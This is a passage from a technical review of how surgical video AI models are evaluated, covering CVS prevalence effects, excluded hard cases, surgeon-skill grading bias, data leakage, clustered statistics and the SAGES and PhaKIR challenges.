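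A model can keep exactly the same sensitivity and specificity and still become much less trustworthy, because the meaning of its verdict depends on how often surgeons achieve the CVS. If p is that frequency, the precision of the "CVS achieved" verdicts is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 is used on 1,000 operations at each of two hospitals.

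| | 40% achieve the CVS | 12% achieve the CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "achieved" verdicts | 320 | 96 |
| Wrong "achieved" verdicts | 60 | 88 |
| "Achieved" verdicts that are right | 84% | 52% |
| "Not achieved" verdicts that are right | 87% | 97% |

At the second hospital, a verdict of "achieved" would be wrong almost half the time, but a verdict of "not achieved" would be more reliable than at the first.

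Real frequencies vary even more widely. Surgeons achieved the CVS in 74% of the Tel Aviv operations. In Sichuan, China, *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports rates of 18% without inflammation and 10% with it, excluding operations in which the surgeon went straight to a bailout. In Tel Aviv, 93.5% of the system's "achieved" predictions were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 35% would be correct in the Sichuan cases with inflammation. Cosma and colleagues mention a set of 431 videos in which the CVS was achieved in 4.3%, so a model that always predicted "not achieved" would be 96% accurate on it.

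The rate can also change within one hospital. Dayan and colleagues report that an earlier quality programme raised it from 39% to 69% in three months. Hospitals cannot rely on written operation reports to measure their own rate. The Tel Aviv reports recorded the CVS as achieved in 92.5% of operations, including 59 of the 72 in which the expert reviewers judged that it was not.

### Operations left out of the data

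Corallino and colleagues list the exclusion rules of 25 studies of AI in gallbladder removal. Sixteen of the studies left out operations for reasons related to difficulty or visibility, such as severe inflammation, bleeding, abnormal anatomy, bailout procedures, conversion to open surgery or an unclear picture.

Some of these choices are reasonable early in development. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* excluded moderate and severe inflammation to establish a baseline, and acknowledges that the system has yet to prove useful where surgeons need it most. Other exclusions happen before anyone designs a model. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study of surgeons in Mexico, accepted patients with any degree of inflammation but excluded operations converted to open surgery and inadequate recordings.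 An archive built under the same rules would lack many of the worst cases.

Excluding hard cases often has little effect on the average score, which makes the problem easy to miss. In the study of complex gallbladder operations, removing the 12 hardest test cases would have raised accuracy only from 89% to about 90.5%, but it would have hidden the fall to 81% on those cases. If the hardest operations are also the most likely to end in injury, average accuracy over all cases is a poor measure of safety.

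Excluding conversions and bailouts from a test also creates a problem because it selects operations by how they ended, which nobody knows at the start. A model running live will process the whole difficult stretch before the surgeon changes plan.

Case selection can leave a test with no failures to detect. Cosma and colleagues describe a trial on 40 elective operations in which the AI system and three surgeons all judged that every operation had achieved the CVS. A model that always answered "achieved" would also have scored perfectly. A separate live test on 40 elective operations was more informative because it included six cases without the CVS. The model withheld confirmation in all six, but that result is statistically compatible with a true specificity of little more than 50%.

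*The digital scalpel* argues that nearly all evidence on CVS models comes from elective, mostly uninflamed cases, where a good surgeon needs help least. The Tel Aviv study is an important exception. Its hospital recorded operations routinely, and the researchers included consecutive cases, most of them inflamed.

### Age, sex, body mass, ethnicity and country

Much less is known about how accuracy varies with patients' personal characteristics. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of skill assessment, 13 of which used AI, and found that they reported patients' characteristics inconsistently and often did not state whether operations were elective or urgent. Cosma and colleagues found few studies with separate results for patients with obesity and recommend that researchers always report body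 mass index and previous abdominal surgery. In the study of complex gallbladder operations, the main table of dataset characteristics lists complexity and complications but not age, sex or body mass.

Researchers sometimes use these characteristics without testing whether accuracy varies with them. Kardish and colleagues adjusted for age and sex when they used AI severity grades to predict complications. That adjustment does not show whether the grades are equally accurate for men and women, or for younger and older patients.

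Body mass affects the image most directly, through fat. Age could matter because older patients are more likely to have had earlier operations, which leave adhesions. Skin colour, a known difficulty for models that analyse photographs of skin, is rarely visible inside the abdomen. Ethnicity could still have an indirect effect if it influences which hospital treats a patient or how advanced the disease is at surgery. Without results for each group, researchers cannot tell how much any of these mechanisms matters.

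The effect of country is also hard to separate from the effect of hospital. The study of complex operations used videos from four hospitals in Israel and the Strasbourg hospital that supplied Cholec80. A model trained only on the Israeli hospitals was 87% accurate on the French videos, within the range for Israeli hospitals left out of training. The change of country therefore caused no obvious extra loss of accuracy, although the operations in Cholec80 are unusually regular and may be easier.

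### Bias between groups of surgeons

Models can also be biased for or against some surgeons, especially when grading their skill. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examined a system called SAIS on videos of surgeons stitching the bladder to the urethra during robotic prostate removal. For each stitch, SAIS labels two skills as low or high. Needle handling depends on how often the surgeon has to regrip the needle, and needle driving on how smoothly it passes through tissue. Trained raters who did not know the surgeons' experience supplied the correct labels.

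The researchers split 78 videos from the University of Southern California (USC) into training, validation and test sets in ten ways and trained a version of SAIS on each split. They also tested every version on 60 videos from St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and 20 from Houston Methodist Hospital. Their main measure was the share of "low skill" verdicts that were right. If this share differs between groups, surgeons in one group more often receive an undeserved low grade, which Kiyasseh and colleagues call an underskilling bias. An overskilling bias is the equivalent difference for "high skill" verdicts.

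| "Low skill" verdicts that were right | Up to 100 robotic operations | More than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 71% | 75% |
| Needle driving, USC | 85% | 75% |
| Needle driving, Houston | 57% | 80% |

The disadvantaged group changed with the skill and the hospital, so an audit of one skill at one hospital could have identified the wrong group. For needle handling, "low skill" verdicts were also less reliable when the patient's prostate was 49 ml or smaller than when it was larger (71% against 75% at USC, 80% against 93% in Germany and 73% against 88% in Houston). Surgeons rarely choose patients by prostate size, so a surgeon's grade could depend partly on which patients happened to need an operation.

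Some of the gap between novices and experts may arise only because low-skill samples are more common among novices, as in the CVS example. In the researchers' data, raters judged 65% of novices' samples and 45% of experts' samples to be low skill. Suppose SAIS identified both low and high skill correctly 80% of the time in each group. Its "low skill" classifications would then be correct 88% of the time for novices and 77% for experts, close to the USC result for needle driving. A larger share of experts' "low skill" classifications would be wrong, even though SAIS assessed both groups' technique equally well.

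Kiyasseh and colleagues retrained SAIS with equal numbers of samples from each experience group and skill level, and the bias remained. But they left the test data unchanged, so the result does not rule out the effect of frequency. In Houston the gap was reversed, which needs another explanation. All the Houston videos came from five surgeons, so one surgeon's habits could have a large effect.

To stop SAIS from relying on irrelevant parts of the video, Kiyasseh and colleagues proposed a remedy called TWIX, which trains the system to identify which frames matter as well as to grade the skill. Two raters marked the relevant moments in low-skill USC videos, such as repeated regripping of the needle. Training then minimised the sum of the errors in the skill grade and in the importance assigned to each frame. The researchers counted TWIX as successful if it improved results for the worst-off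 group, because a gap can also close when results for the better-off group get worse.

At USC, TWIX improved the worst-off experience group's result by 2% for needle handling. For needle driving, the paper gives the improvement as 20% in one passage and 32% in another. Also for needle driving, the worst-off prostate-size group improved by 19% at USC but only 1% in Germany, and some results in Houston became worse. For needle handling at USC, adding training samples reduced underskilling bias by 3.7% and pretraining on surgical video reduced it by 7.7%, compared with 3.0% for TWIX. But both alternatives increased overskilling bias by about 7%, whereas TWIX reduced it by 4%.

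The frames that SAIS highlights to explain its grades also varied in quality. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) measured how well these frames matched those chosen by human raters, using the area under the precision-recall curve. For needle handling, the score at USC was 0.54 with smaller prostates and 0.47 with larger ones. Germany showed no difference, and Houston had higher scores with larger prostates. TWIX raised the overall USC score for needle handling from 0.49 to 0.68 but made little difference for needle driving, in which the important moments vary more from stitch to stitch.

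Neither paper tests for bias by the race, ethnicity or sex of practising surgeons, because the samples were too small. The only comparison by sex involved medical students stitching a gel model, and SAIS gave undeserved low grades to men more often than to women.

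## Test designs and statistics for unfamiliar hospitals

Researchers detected most of the performance losses described so far by testing models on operations that differed from the training data in some known way. Ordinary tests would have missed many of these losses because they use data from the same hospital as the training data, and sometimes from the same operations. How researchers divide their data therefore limits what a new hospital can learn from a model's test score.

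### Seven designs

| Design | What is new in the test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame split | Only the individual frames | Any new operation |
| Split by operation | Patients | New surgeons, equipment and routines |
| Split by surgeon | Patients and surgeons | New equipment and hospital routines |
| Split by time | Later patients, and whatever the hospital has changed since | Other hospitals |
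| Leave-one-hospital-out | One hospital at a time | A single finished model |
| External validation | A hospital, for a finished model | Usually, live use |
| Prospective validation | Operations performed after the study starts | Other hospitals, if only the training hospital takes part |

Any claim about new patients requires at least a split by operation, but the training and test sets still share most other conditions. For example, a random split of Cholec80 by operation almost always puts some of its 13 surgeons in both sets. A split by surgeon prevents a model from scoring better because it learned the habits of a surgeon who is also in the test set. A split by time, with older operations for training and newer ones for testing, can show the effect of a new camera or technique, but only if one was introduced between the two periods.

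In a leave-one-hospital-out test, researchers train a model on all hospitals but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each hospital. The study of complex gallbladder operations used this design. Each round produces a different model, so the test evaluates a training method rather than a product. Developers can easily spoil the test by adjusting the model's settings after seeing results for the left-out hospitals, because none of the hospitals is then unseen. They can avoid this by choosing each round's settings using only that round's training hospitals.

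In *external validation*, researchers test a finished model, without changing it, on data from an unseen hospital. This most closely matches the situation of a hospital that buys a model. It measures the total drop in performance, but finding the cause requires tests that change one factor at a time or paired recordings such as the robotic replays.

### How leakage inflates a score

*Data leakage* means that information from the test data reaches training. Splitting video frames at random causes a lot of it. Suppose researchers take one frame per second and randomly assign 60% of the frames to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. For a typical test frame, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the four frames within two seconds of it is in the training set. That training frame shows the same patient, the same instruments and nearly the same view as the test frame. A network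 that has memorised the training frame and its label can therefore get the test frame right without having learned anything that applies to another patient.

Reinke and colleagues tested a standard segmentation network on videos of bowel surgery. Its Dice score for instruments was 0.74 when frames were split at random, but 0.55 on patients who were absent from training. The dataset covers only 30 operations, so a 20% test set contains at most six patients and the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Random splits have also inflated scores in other kinds of medical imaging. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study in which randomly splitting slices of brain scans inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%, and another in which a similar mistake with tissue images inflated scores by up to 41%.

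Researchers can also inherit leakage by using a public dataset's published split. *UltraFlwr* (2025) reports that the original split of m2cai16-tool-locations, a dataset of ten gallbladder operations, put neighbouring frames of the same video into different subsets.

Finding leakage does not show how much it affects the results. Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, examined a public dataset of images from cameras that patients swallow. Seven videos appeared in both the official training and test sets and supplied about 22% of the test frames. When the researchers removed these videos from the test, their own network's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Removing the videos also changed the mix of findings in the test, which may have hidden some inflation. A clean split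 is still no substitute for external validation. On images from a hospital in India, the best of 19 networks scored only 0.207, although that test used eight of the original eleven categories, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Two datasets with different names may also share operations. Some of the m2cai16 data, for example, come from Cholec80, so training on one and testing on the other is not necessarily an external test. Pretraining makes such overlaps harder to avoid, because a large model's pretraining data may already include the test videos. To avoid this, *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) removed all test videos from the pretraining data and also tested the model on types of operation that were absent from pretraining. Outsiders cannot take these precautions with a commercial model whose training data are secret.

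When data are scarce, strict separation can leave some classes out of training or evaluation. The intended test set in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) was CholecSeg8k, which contains clips from 17 patients. Only four clips did not overlap with the pretraining data, and one of the seven classes did not occur in those four. Regmi and Jha faced a similar problem. Four of their eleven categories each came from a single training video, so they could not put any of those four in both training and validation without leakage.

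### EndoDigest at four new hospitals

EndoDigest, the system that extracts clips for checking the CVS, had a 91% success rate on its developers' own dataset. *Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier* (Lavanchy, Vardazaryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a range of 64% to 79% on external data.

The external figures come from *Multicentric validation of EndoDigest* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022), which collected 174 videos from four Italian hospitals and analysed 144. Each clip runs from two minutes before the estimated moment when the surgeon cuts the gallbladder's duct to 30 seconds after it. Surgeons judged that 108 of the 144 clips (75%) documented the CVS effectively. The timing error averaged 124 seconds, with a standard deviation of 271 seconds. Because this error cannot be negative, a standard deviation this large means that a minority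 of very large errors raised the average. If the estimate is 124 seconds late, the clip begins after the surgeon has cut the duct.

Chance at the new hospitals does not explain the fall from 91%, because with 144 operations the 95% confidence interval around 75% runs from about 68% to 82%. But the differences between the four hospitals could easily be chance. If each contributed 36 operations and the true success rate was 75% everywhere, the best and worst hospitals would still typically differ by about 15 points, the same gap the study found. The study therefore provides good evidence that performance drops outside the development data, but almost none about which hospitals have the largest drop.

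The external test was also easier than routine use because Mascagni and colleagues excluded incomplete recordings, bailout procedures and operations in which surgeons X-rayed the bile ducts. If all 30 excluded videos had counted as failures, the success rate would have been 62%. The researchers conclude that EndoDigest is robust enough to document the CVS despite very different workflows. That may be true for a hospital that wants help finding clips in an archive, where a person can correct errors, but one failure in four would be too many for a record that nobody checks.

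A test set described as "external" can include a hospital that supplied training data. Lavanchy and colleagues developed a network that finds frames filmed outside the patient's body, so that hospitals can remove them for privacy. The network had an F1 of 99.5% on its internal test and between 92.8% and 97.2% at the six centres in its external test. One of the six was Strasbourg, which had also supplied the training videos, so only five were unseen hospitals. The AUC stayed above 99% at all six, which suggests that much of the loss in F1 came from the decision threshold.

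### Tests in live operations

In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure before the operations take place, so they cannot choose convenient videos afterwards. If the model runs live, they can also measure delays and technical failures. However, a prospective study at the training hospital does not show how the model performs elsewhere, so it cannot replace external validation.

*Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), a review of 113 studies in general surgery, found 13 that had run a model in real time during surgery. Each covered between 1 and 51 operations, mostly at a single hospital. Some included only elective cases or patients without earlier abdominal surgery, which excludes many difficult operations. In five studies, the operating surgeons did not see the model's output. Hiding the output protects patients from an unproven system and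 gives a clean measure of accuracy, but it cannot show whether surgeons would operate better with the model.

Good detection accuracy does not guarantee clinical benefit. Reinke and colleagues cite systems that detect polyps during bowel examinations. These systems had good detection scores, but in a randomised trial in community practice they did not increase the detection of clinically important growths. They also lengthened examinations and produced more irrelevant findings.

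### How often researchers use the stronger designs

*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 188 studies of models that locate instruments or anatomy in minimally invasive abdominal surgery. Most studies used small datasets, with a median of 40 patients among those that gave a number, and 70.7% used data from a single institution. Only 10.1% tested their models on external data, and 2.1% reported confidence intervals. Researchers split the data by patient in 58.5% of the studies. In another 29.8%, they split it by frame, which may have inflated the scores.

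The review of 113 studies reports a similar figure, 12%, for external or multicentre validation. This usually meant that developers tested their own model on data from elsewhere, not that independent researchers evaluated it. The two reviews overlap in period and topic, so their findings are not fully independent. But the 113-study review includes phase recognition, which Carstens and colleagues excluded unless a study also located objects, so the shortage of external tests is not confined to one task.

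There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Cosma and colleagues note that many reports on gallbladder anatomy come from a few linked research programmes, which publish successive versions of their systems. Papers from the same programme may share hospitals, videos and annotators.

Reinke and colleagues used a Delphi process to look more closely at how researchers validate surgical models. In this process, experts answer questionnaires individually, receive feedback on the group's answers and revise the proposals over several rounds. The study began with a survey in 2023 and involved 92 experts in surgery, computer vision and data science. Over six rounds, they compiled a list of 18 common mistakes and 124 recommended practices. Between 46% and 70% of the experts took part in each round, and 70% were based in Europe, so the list represents the views of a well-connected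 part of the field more than a global consensus.

To find out how common the mistakes are, the team examined all 46 relevant papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading venue for medical image analysis. Two people screened each paper, and a senior researcher resolved their disagreements. One person later checked 89 papers from the 2025 conference in less detail.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
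| Median number of test videos | 22 | 10 |
| Papers that clearly reported an untouched test set | 47% | 22% |
| Papers that left this unclear | 37% | 74% |
| Papers with nested data that accounted for the nesting | 5% | 1% |
| Papers with confidence intervals | 1 of 46 | 1 of 89 |

Practice had evidently not improved, but the apparent decline in untouched test sets could partly reflect the different screening method.

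The recommendations on splitting data mostly limit choices that developers could misuse, even unintentionally. Developers should choose the split before they see any results, match it to the claim they want to make, use the final test set only once, and record every access to it. If they discover leakage, they should treat the test set as compromised, repeat the test with a corrected split, and report how the results changed. When data are too scarce for a separate test set, the experts accept cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, but not as evidence that a model will work at other hospitals.

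### How much information the frames contain

Even with a clean split, a large number of test frames can give a false impression of precision. Suppose a test set contains m frames from each operation. Each frame's score has variance σ², and any two frames from the same operation have correlation r. The sum of the m scores then has variance mσ² from the individual frames plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the operation's average score:

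(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the frames were independent, the variance would be only σ² / m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *design effect*, and dividing the total number of frames by it gives the equivalent number of independent frames. For 20 videos of 1,000 frames and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the 20,000 frames carry about as much information as 67 independent ones.

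| Videos | Frames per video | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 130 |

Labelling more frames from the same 20 operations soon adds almost no precision, because those frames can never be worth more than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent frames, where 0.3 is the correlation between frames from the same operation. Adding operations keeps improving precision. If the model is 90% accurate on the 20,000 frames, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, but a calculation that treats the frames as independent gives 0.4.

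Training also seems to benefit from more videos, even when the number of frames stays the same. When Regmi and Jha drew their 2,010 training frames from up to eight videos per category instead of up to four, 17 of the 19 networks improved.

The formula also applies to operations within hospitals, as it does to frames within operations. If results from the same hospital had a correlation of only 0.05, 144 operations divided equally among four hospitals would estimate performance at hospitals in general about as precisely as 52 independent operations.

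### The hierarchical bootstrap

The formula assumes operations of equal length and a simple average, whereas real videos vary in length and measures such as mAP are more complicated. The *hierarchical bootstrap* avoids these assumptions by imitating the way the data arose. For a test set of N operations, it works as follows:

1. Draw N operations at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
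2. For each operation drawn, draw as many frames as it contains, again with replacement.
3. Calculate the score on the resulting set of frames.
4. Repeat these steps 1,000 times.
5. Sort the 1,000 scores and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

An ordinary bootstrap draws frames from the whole test set as if each came from a different patient. To compare two models, researchers should calculate both scores on the same resampled frames and build the interval from the difference between them, because a hard operation tends to lower both scores.

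Reinke and colleagues applied both kinds of bootstrap to two tasks. In one, ten algorithms segmented instruments in 2,231 frames from ten bowel operations. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals for Dice were wider than the other bootstrap's by a median factor of 2.3 across the algorithms. By the formula above, the design effect is about 5, so the frames gave roughly as much information as 420 independent frames.

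The second task was to recognise actions in gallbladder surgery, each defined by an instrument, what it does and the tissue it acts on. Here the hierarchical intervals were 13.3 times as wide for mAP and 7.2 times as wide for top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer was among the model's five best guesses. Correlation between frames cannot fully explain the larger figure. The paper reports 3,946 frames from 45 videos, or about 88 per video. Even if all frames in a video were identical, the interval for a simple average would widen by a factor of only √88, or 9.4. mAP averages over 100 kinds of action, many of them rare, so it can change sharply when a resample omits the few videos that contain a rare action. The hierarchical version also averaged scores within each video, which may have added to the difference.

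With very few operations, the method tends to underestimate how much operations vary. It also accounts only for variation at the levels that researchers resample. If all the operations come from one hospital, the interval applies only to new operations at that hospital. With data from several hospitals, researchers can resample hospitals first, but three or four are too few for a reliable result.

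The order of averaging also affects rankings. Reinke and colleagues ranked the ten segmentation algorithms by their performance on the worst 5% of cases, first over all frames and then with five other schemes that averaged by video, by surgical phase or by both. Four of the five produced a different winner. The typical Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.68, which means that about 7 of the 45 pairs of algorithms changed order. The experts recommend calculating a score for each video before averaging, so that long operations do not dominate, and reporting uncertainty only for independent units, such as patients.

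### Averages, subgroups and the worst group

An average can hide a condition in which a model nearly always fails. *Stratified reporting* means giving separate results for groups of cases, such as smoky frames, inflamed gallbladders or individual hospitals. Reinke and colleagues did this for seven algorithms that outline each instrument separately. In the 260 frames where instruments crossed, the median Dice score was 0.34 lower than over all 2,231 frames, and for one algorithm it was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion caused smaller drops. A surgeon who saw only the overall score would not expect a model to fail when instruments cross, which often happens at important moments.

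These groups overlap because a frame with crossing instruments may also contain smoke or blood. The results therefore show where the algorithms fail but, unlike the robotic replays, cannot isolate the cause.

*Worst-group reporting* goes further and highlights the lowest score among the groups. This makes sense when an error could injure a patient, because good results in easy operations do not compensate for poor ones in hard operations. The experts recommend including the worst clinically relevant group in every report, and one competition on the CVS scores robustness separately from average performance.

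But results from small groups can look alarming or reassuring by chance. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of operations at each of ten hospitals, and researchers test it on five operations at each. There is a 95% chance that the measured success rate will be 60% or lower in at least one hospital, and a 45% chance that it will be 40% or lower in at least one. Reporting the worst hospital's result would then suggest a problem that does not exist. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the groups in advance and giving a confidence interval for each, calculated from the number of operations rather than frames. The 260 frames with crossing instruments, for example, come from ten operations at most.

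A perfect result in a small group is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model with a true success rate of only 55% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in five out of five operations. To rule out a success rate below 95% with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need 59 operations in that group with no failures. In the 2025 conference papers, the median test set had ten videos in total.

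## Competitions that score models on varied surgical data

Competition organisers release labelled training data, then score every team's finished model on videos that the teams never receive. Teams therefore cannot choose a convenient test set, and all the models are tested on the same operations. The SegSTRONG-C competition used robot replays. Three others used recordings of real surgery and tried in different ways to measure how well models perform on varied data.

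### The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) organised the largest of these competitions in 2024. According to *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025), 54 institutions in 24 countries contributed videos of gallbladder removal. Over three years the organisers received 1,419 videos, rejected 387 as ineligible and prepared 1,000 for the competition. From each they took the 90 seconds before the surgeon first clipped the gallbladder's duct or artery.

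Of the 106 potential annotators the organisers were in contact with, 27 passed an exam that required 75% agreement with expert ratings, and 20 joined the final pool. For each clip, three annotators marked every five seconds whether each of the three CVS criteria was met, then stated their overall confidence in their ratings. The organisers used the majority vote as the correct label.

Teams received 700 clips for training, and the organisers kept 300 for testing. Thirteen teams from nine countries each submitted one model. The models could use only current and earlier frames, as they would have to during surgery. The organisers ranked them separately for accuracy, robustness and calibration.

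The competition measured accuracy as the mAP over the three criteria. Surgeons had met the criteria in about 12%, 24% and 14% of the labelled frames, so random guessing would give an mAP of about 17%. The two lowest teams scored below that, at 14% and 16%.

### The robustness score

The organisers regrouped the 300 test clips by device, country, surgical approach, annotator confidence and the use of two imaging aids, an X-ray of the bile ducts and a fluorescent dye. They calculated the mAP on ten such groupings and used the second-lowest result as the measure of robustness.

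A model that scored 74, 72, 71, 70, 69, 68, 66, 63, 59 and 40 on the ten groupings would get a robustness score of 59, its second-lowest result. It would still get 59 if the last result were 10 instead of 40. Alapatt and colleagues dropped the lowest result to limit the influence of extreme outliers, which is reasonable because some groups were small. Only 34 test clips showed robotic surgery, and the two imaging aids appeared in 17 and 22. But a model can then fail completely in one condition without lowering its robustness score, and worst-group reporting is meant to expose such failures.

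The table shows the six teams that beat the baseline on both accuracy and robustness. The baseline is LG-DG, an earlier model designed to transfer between hospitals, which the organisers retrained on the competition data.

| Team | Accuracy (mAP) | Robustness score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 69.09 | 57.71 | 0.058 |
| theator | 68.87 | 58.11 | 0.022 |
| SDS-HD | 68.80 | 59.06 | 0.024 |
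| mmll | 64.26 | 56.33 | 0.044 |
| TUE-VCA | 62.89 | 53.13 | 0.052 |
| Pandas | 61.50 | 51.66 | 0.023 |
| LG-DG (baseline) | 59.05 | 50.62 | 0.124 |

SDS-HD, the most robust team, improved on the baseline by about 17% in both accuracy and robustness. However, both models lost the same proportion of their performance in difficult groups, with robustness scores 14% below their overall mAP.

Averaging over the criteria also hides larger losses on individual ones. For the separation of the lower gallbladder from the liver, SDS-HD's mAP fell from 66 over all clips to 41 when the organisers applied the robustness rule to that criterion alone, and Farm's fell from 65 to 35. A surgeon has to meet all three criteria, so a model that is unreliable on one of them assesses the whole check poorly.

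The accuracy and robustness rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. This is partly because both scores come from the same clips, and a model that can hardly recognise the CVS will do badly however the organisers group the clips. The top three teams, however, ranked in reverse order on the two scores. Their accuracy differed by only 0.3 points and their robustness by 1.4, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so either order could be due to chance.

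### Calibration ranks the teams differently

A well-calibrated model gives probabilities that match how certain it should be. The organisers built the target probability for each frame from the annotators' votes and confidence:

target = average over the three annotators of 0.5 + (vote − 0.5) × confidence

A vote is 1 for "achieved" and 0 for "not achieved". If two annotators vote "achieved" with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, and the third votes "not achieved" with confidence 0.4, the three terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is 0.67. The calibration error, known as the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's probability and this target. In this example, a predicted probability of 0.95 would give a squared error of 0.08, and 0.6 would give 0.004.

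The calibration ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with each of the other two rankings. Farm ranked first for accuracy but ninth for calibration. The team CVS HUST ranked sixth for calibration even though its mAP of 16 was no better than guessing. Most frames had low targets, so a model could keep its error small by giving nearly every frame the same low probability. A good calibration score is therefore useful only alongside good accuracy.

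The organisers calculated calibration over the whole test set, not separately for each grouping, so the results do not show whether a model's probabilities stay reliable when the device or country changes. This would be worth testing because, in the endoscopy studies, changing the image processing often shifted a model's scores enough to make its threshold unsuitable.

### How different the test clips were

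The challenge does not test models at unseen hospitals. The organisers describe the split between training and test clips as random and do not report keeping each hospital's clips in a single set. If a hospital contributed ten clips, a random split would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of putting them all in the test set. Nearly every hospital with more than a few clips must therefore have been in the training data. The training clips came from 23 of the 24 countries, and both sets covered the same eight device vendors.

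Device data were missing for 114 of the 300 test clips (38%) but only 156 of the 700 training clips (22%). The device groupings could therefore cover at most 186 test clips. A purely random split would almost never produce such a large difference in missing data, so the organisers may have collected or documented the two sets differently.

A low score in one grouping is also hard to interpret, because mAP depends on how often surgeons meet the criteria. Precision falls when success is rarer, as in the earlier comparison of two hospitals. A group of clips in which surgeons achieved the CVS less often can therefore lower a model's robustness score, even if the model is just as good at telling frames that meet the criteria from frames that don't.

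Chance lowers the score too. If ten results follow a bell curve, the second-lowest is typically about one standard deviation below the average. The teams' standard deviations across groupings were roughly 8 to 10 points, close to the gap between accuracy and robustness for the best teams. The gap therefore adds little information beyond the spread itself, and some of that spread must come from the small size of the groups. To separate noise from real sensitivity, the organisers would need to publish the ten results with confidence intervals calculated over operations.

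The organisers removed some of the hardest cases by excluding operations in which the surgeon changed strategy for safety, for example by converting to open surgery, and those without a clear view for 90 seconds before clipping. The remaining clips still varied much more than those in most studies.

Alapatt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between robustness and any choice of architecture or training method. According to the teams' descriptions, however, all five of the most robust entries combined several models, compared with two of the other eight. (The paper gives the first count as four, but SDS-HD also combined five models.) Most of these teams also used broader pretraining, so the competition cannot show which choice helped, and a controlled test may be worthwhile.

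The paper also concludes that the best systems are approaching expert-level performance, but its comparison does not establish this, because it uses a hypothetical expert who is outvoted every time the annotators disagree. The same figures allow a fairer comparison with the average annotator. The annotators disagreed on 23%, 27% and 18% of test frames for the three criteria, and each disagreement left one of the three annotators outvoted. The average annotator therefore matched the majority on 92%, 91% and 94% of frames, compared with 90%, 89% and 92% for Farm's model.

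The accuracies look close, and the annotators had an advantage because their own votes helped form the majority. But accuracy is a generous measure here, because always answering "not achieved" would be right on about 88%, 76% and 86% of frames in the full dataset. Farm's F1 was only 63%.

### PhaKIR: three hospitals with unequal shares

The PhaKIR challenge, also held in 2024, had far fewer operations but included complete videos and reported results for each one. *Comparative validation of surgical phase recognition, instrument keypoint estimation* (Rueckert, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes its 13 gallbladder operations from three German hospitals. Fourteen teams took part in one or more of three tasks: recognising the phase, outlining and naming each instrument, and locating keypoints such as an instrument's tip. *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition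 in Laparoscopic Surgery* describes the eight training videos, which other researchers can request.

Six of the eight training videos came from the university hospital in Munich. The table gives the average score of all teams on each test video, in per cent.

| Test video | Training videos from the same hospital | Phase F1 | Instrument Dice | Keypoint mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, video 6 | 6 | 57 | 49 | 40 |
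| Munich, video 8 | 6 | 44 | 15 | 17 |
| Munich, video 9 | 6 | 63 | 36 | 39 |
| Heidelberg, video 12 | 1 | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| Weilheim-Schongau, video 14 | 1 | 36 | 14 | 11 |

Rueckert and colleagues conclude that Munich's large share of the training data significantly affected the results. Average scores were highest for Munich. Phase F1 was 55% for Munich, 46% for Heidelberg and 36% for Weilheim-Schongau. The gap in instrument Dice was wider, with 33% for Munich, 11% for Heidelberg and 14% for Weilheim-Schongau.

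But one Munich video, video 8, does not fit the explanation. It had a lower phase F1 than the Heidelberg video and almost the same instrument Dice as the Weilheim-Schongau video. With only one test video from each of the smaller contributors, researchers cannot tell whether a low score is due to the hospital or to a difficult operation. Even if the hospital made no difference, the two videos from outside Munich would be the lowest two of the five by chance one time in ten. They were the lowest two for instruments and keypoints, but not for phases. To isolate the effect of training share, researchers would have to vary each hospital's share of the training data and test on the same, larger set of operations.

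The paper also states that no method performed satisfactorily on data from unfamiliar clinical environments. The competition could not test this, because all three hospitals had contributed training videos. The organisers also excluded one video before the start because its instruments differed too much from the others, and did not score an instrument type that appeared only in the test set. Both decisions made the contest fairer but removed differences that could well occur at a new hospital. Rueckert and colleagues suggest that future work train models on one or two hospitals and test them on a third.

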